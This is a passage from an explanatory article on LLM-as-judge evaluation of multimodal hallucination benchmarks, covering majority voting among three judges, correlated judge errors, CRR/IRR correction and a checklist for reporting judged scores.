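A majority vote removes errors that only one judge makes. Gemini-3-pro's rate of 66.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B had little influence on the final 47.7%, because the other two judges often outvoted it. Voting protects a benchmark from one unusually strict or lenient judge when nobody knows in advance which judge that will be.

The majority vote can't correct an error that two of the three judges share, and judges' errors tend to be correlated. The vote can also be less accurate than the best judge alone. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the vote agreed with people, but the three judges' individual agreement rates are consistent with anything from 70% to 100%. If the judges' errors were independent, the vote would agree with people about 90% of the time, less often than GPT-5.2 alone.

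A majority verdict has its own CRR and IRR, so a score based on it needs the same correction as a score from one judge. A developer can measure those rates by comparing the panel's final verdicts with human labels. The panel's breakdown by type of hallucination needs a separate check, because Liu and colleagues didn't use a majority for it. Once an output counted as hallucinated, they kept every type named by any judge that had flagged it.

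### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reporting judged scores. Adapted to multimodal judges, and with the judge's inputs and a second judge added, it comes to this:

- **CRR and IRR, separately and for each judged model.** A single accuracy figure can hide a change in both, as it did in JUPE.
- **The human-labelled sample.** Readers need the number of correct and wrong answers, how the developer chose them, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed. A sample from a different benchmark, or one with planted errors only, may give rates that don't apply.
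- **The raw score and any corrected score, with intervals.** The report should name the method of correction and state whether the interval includes the uncertainty in CRR and IRR. If the two rates are close together, the raw score and the human-only estimate are more informative than a corrected figure.
- **The judge's exact version and everything it received.** This covers the prompt, the reasoning setting, the image resolution, any reference answer, and whether the judge saw the model's explanation or only its final answer.
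- **Results under a second judge, preferably from another developer.** If the ranking changes, the benchmark can't support a claim about which model is better until people have labelled enough answers to settle it. If the ranking stays the same, the judges may still share an error, as both of Fiedler's judges did in biology.
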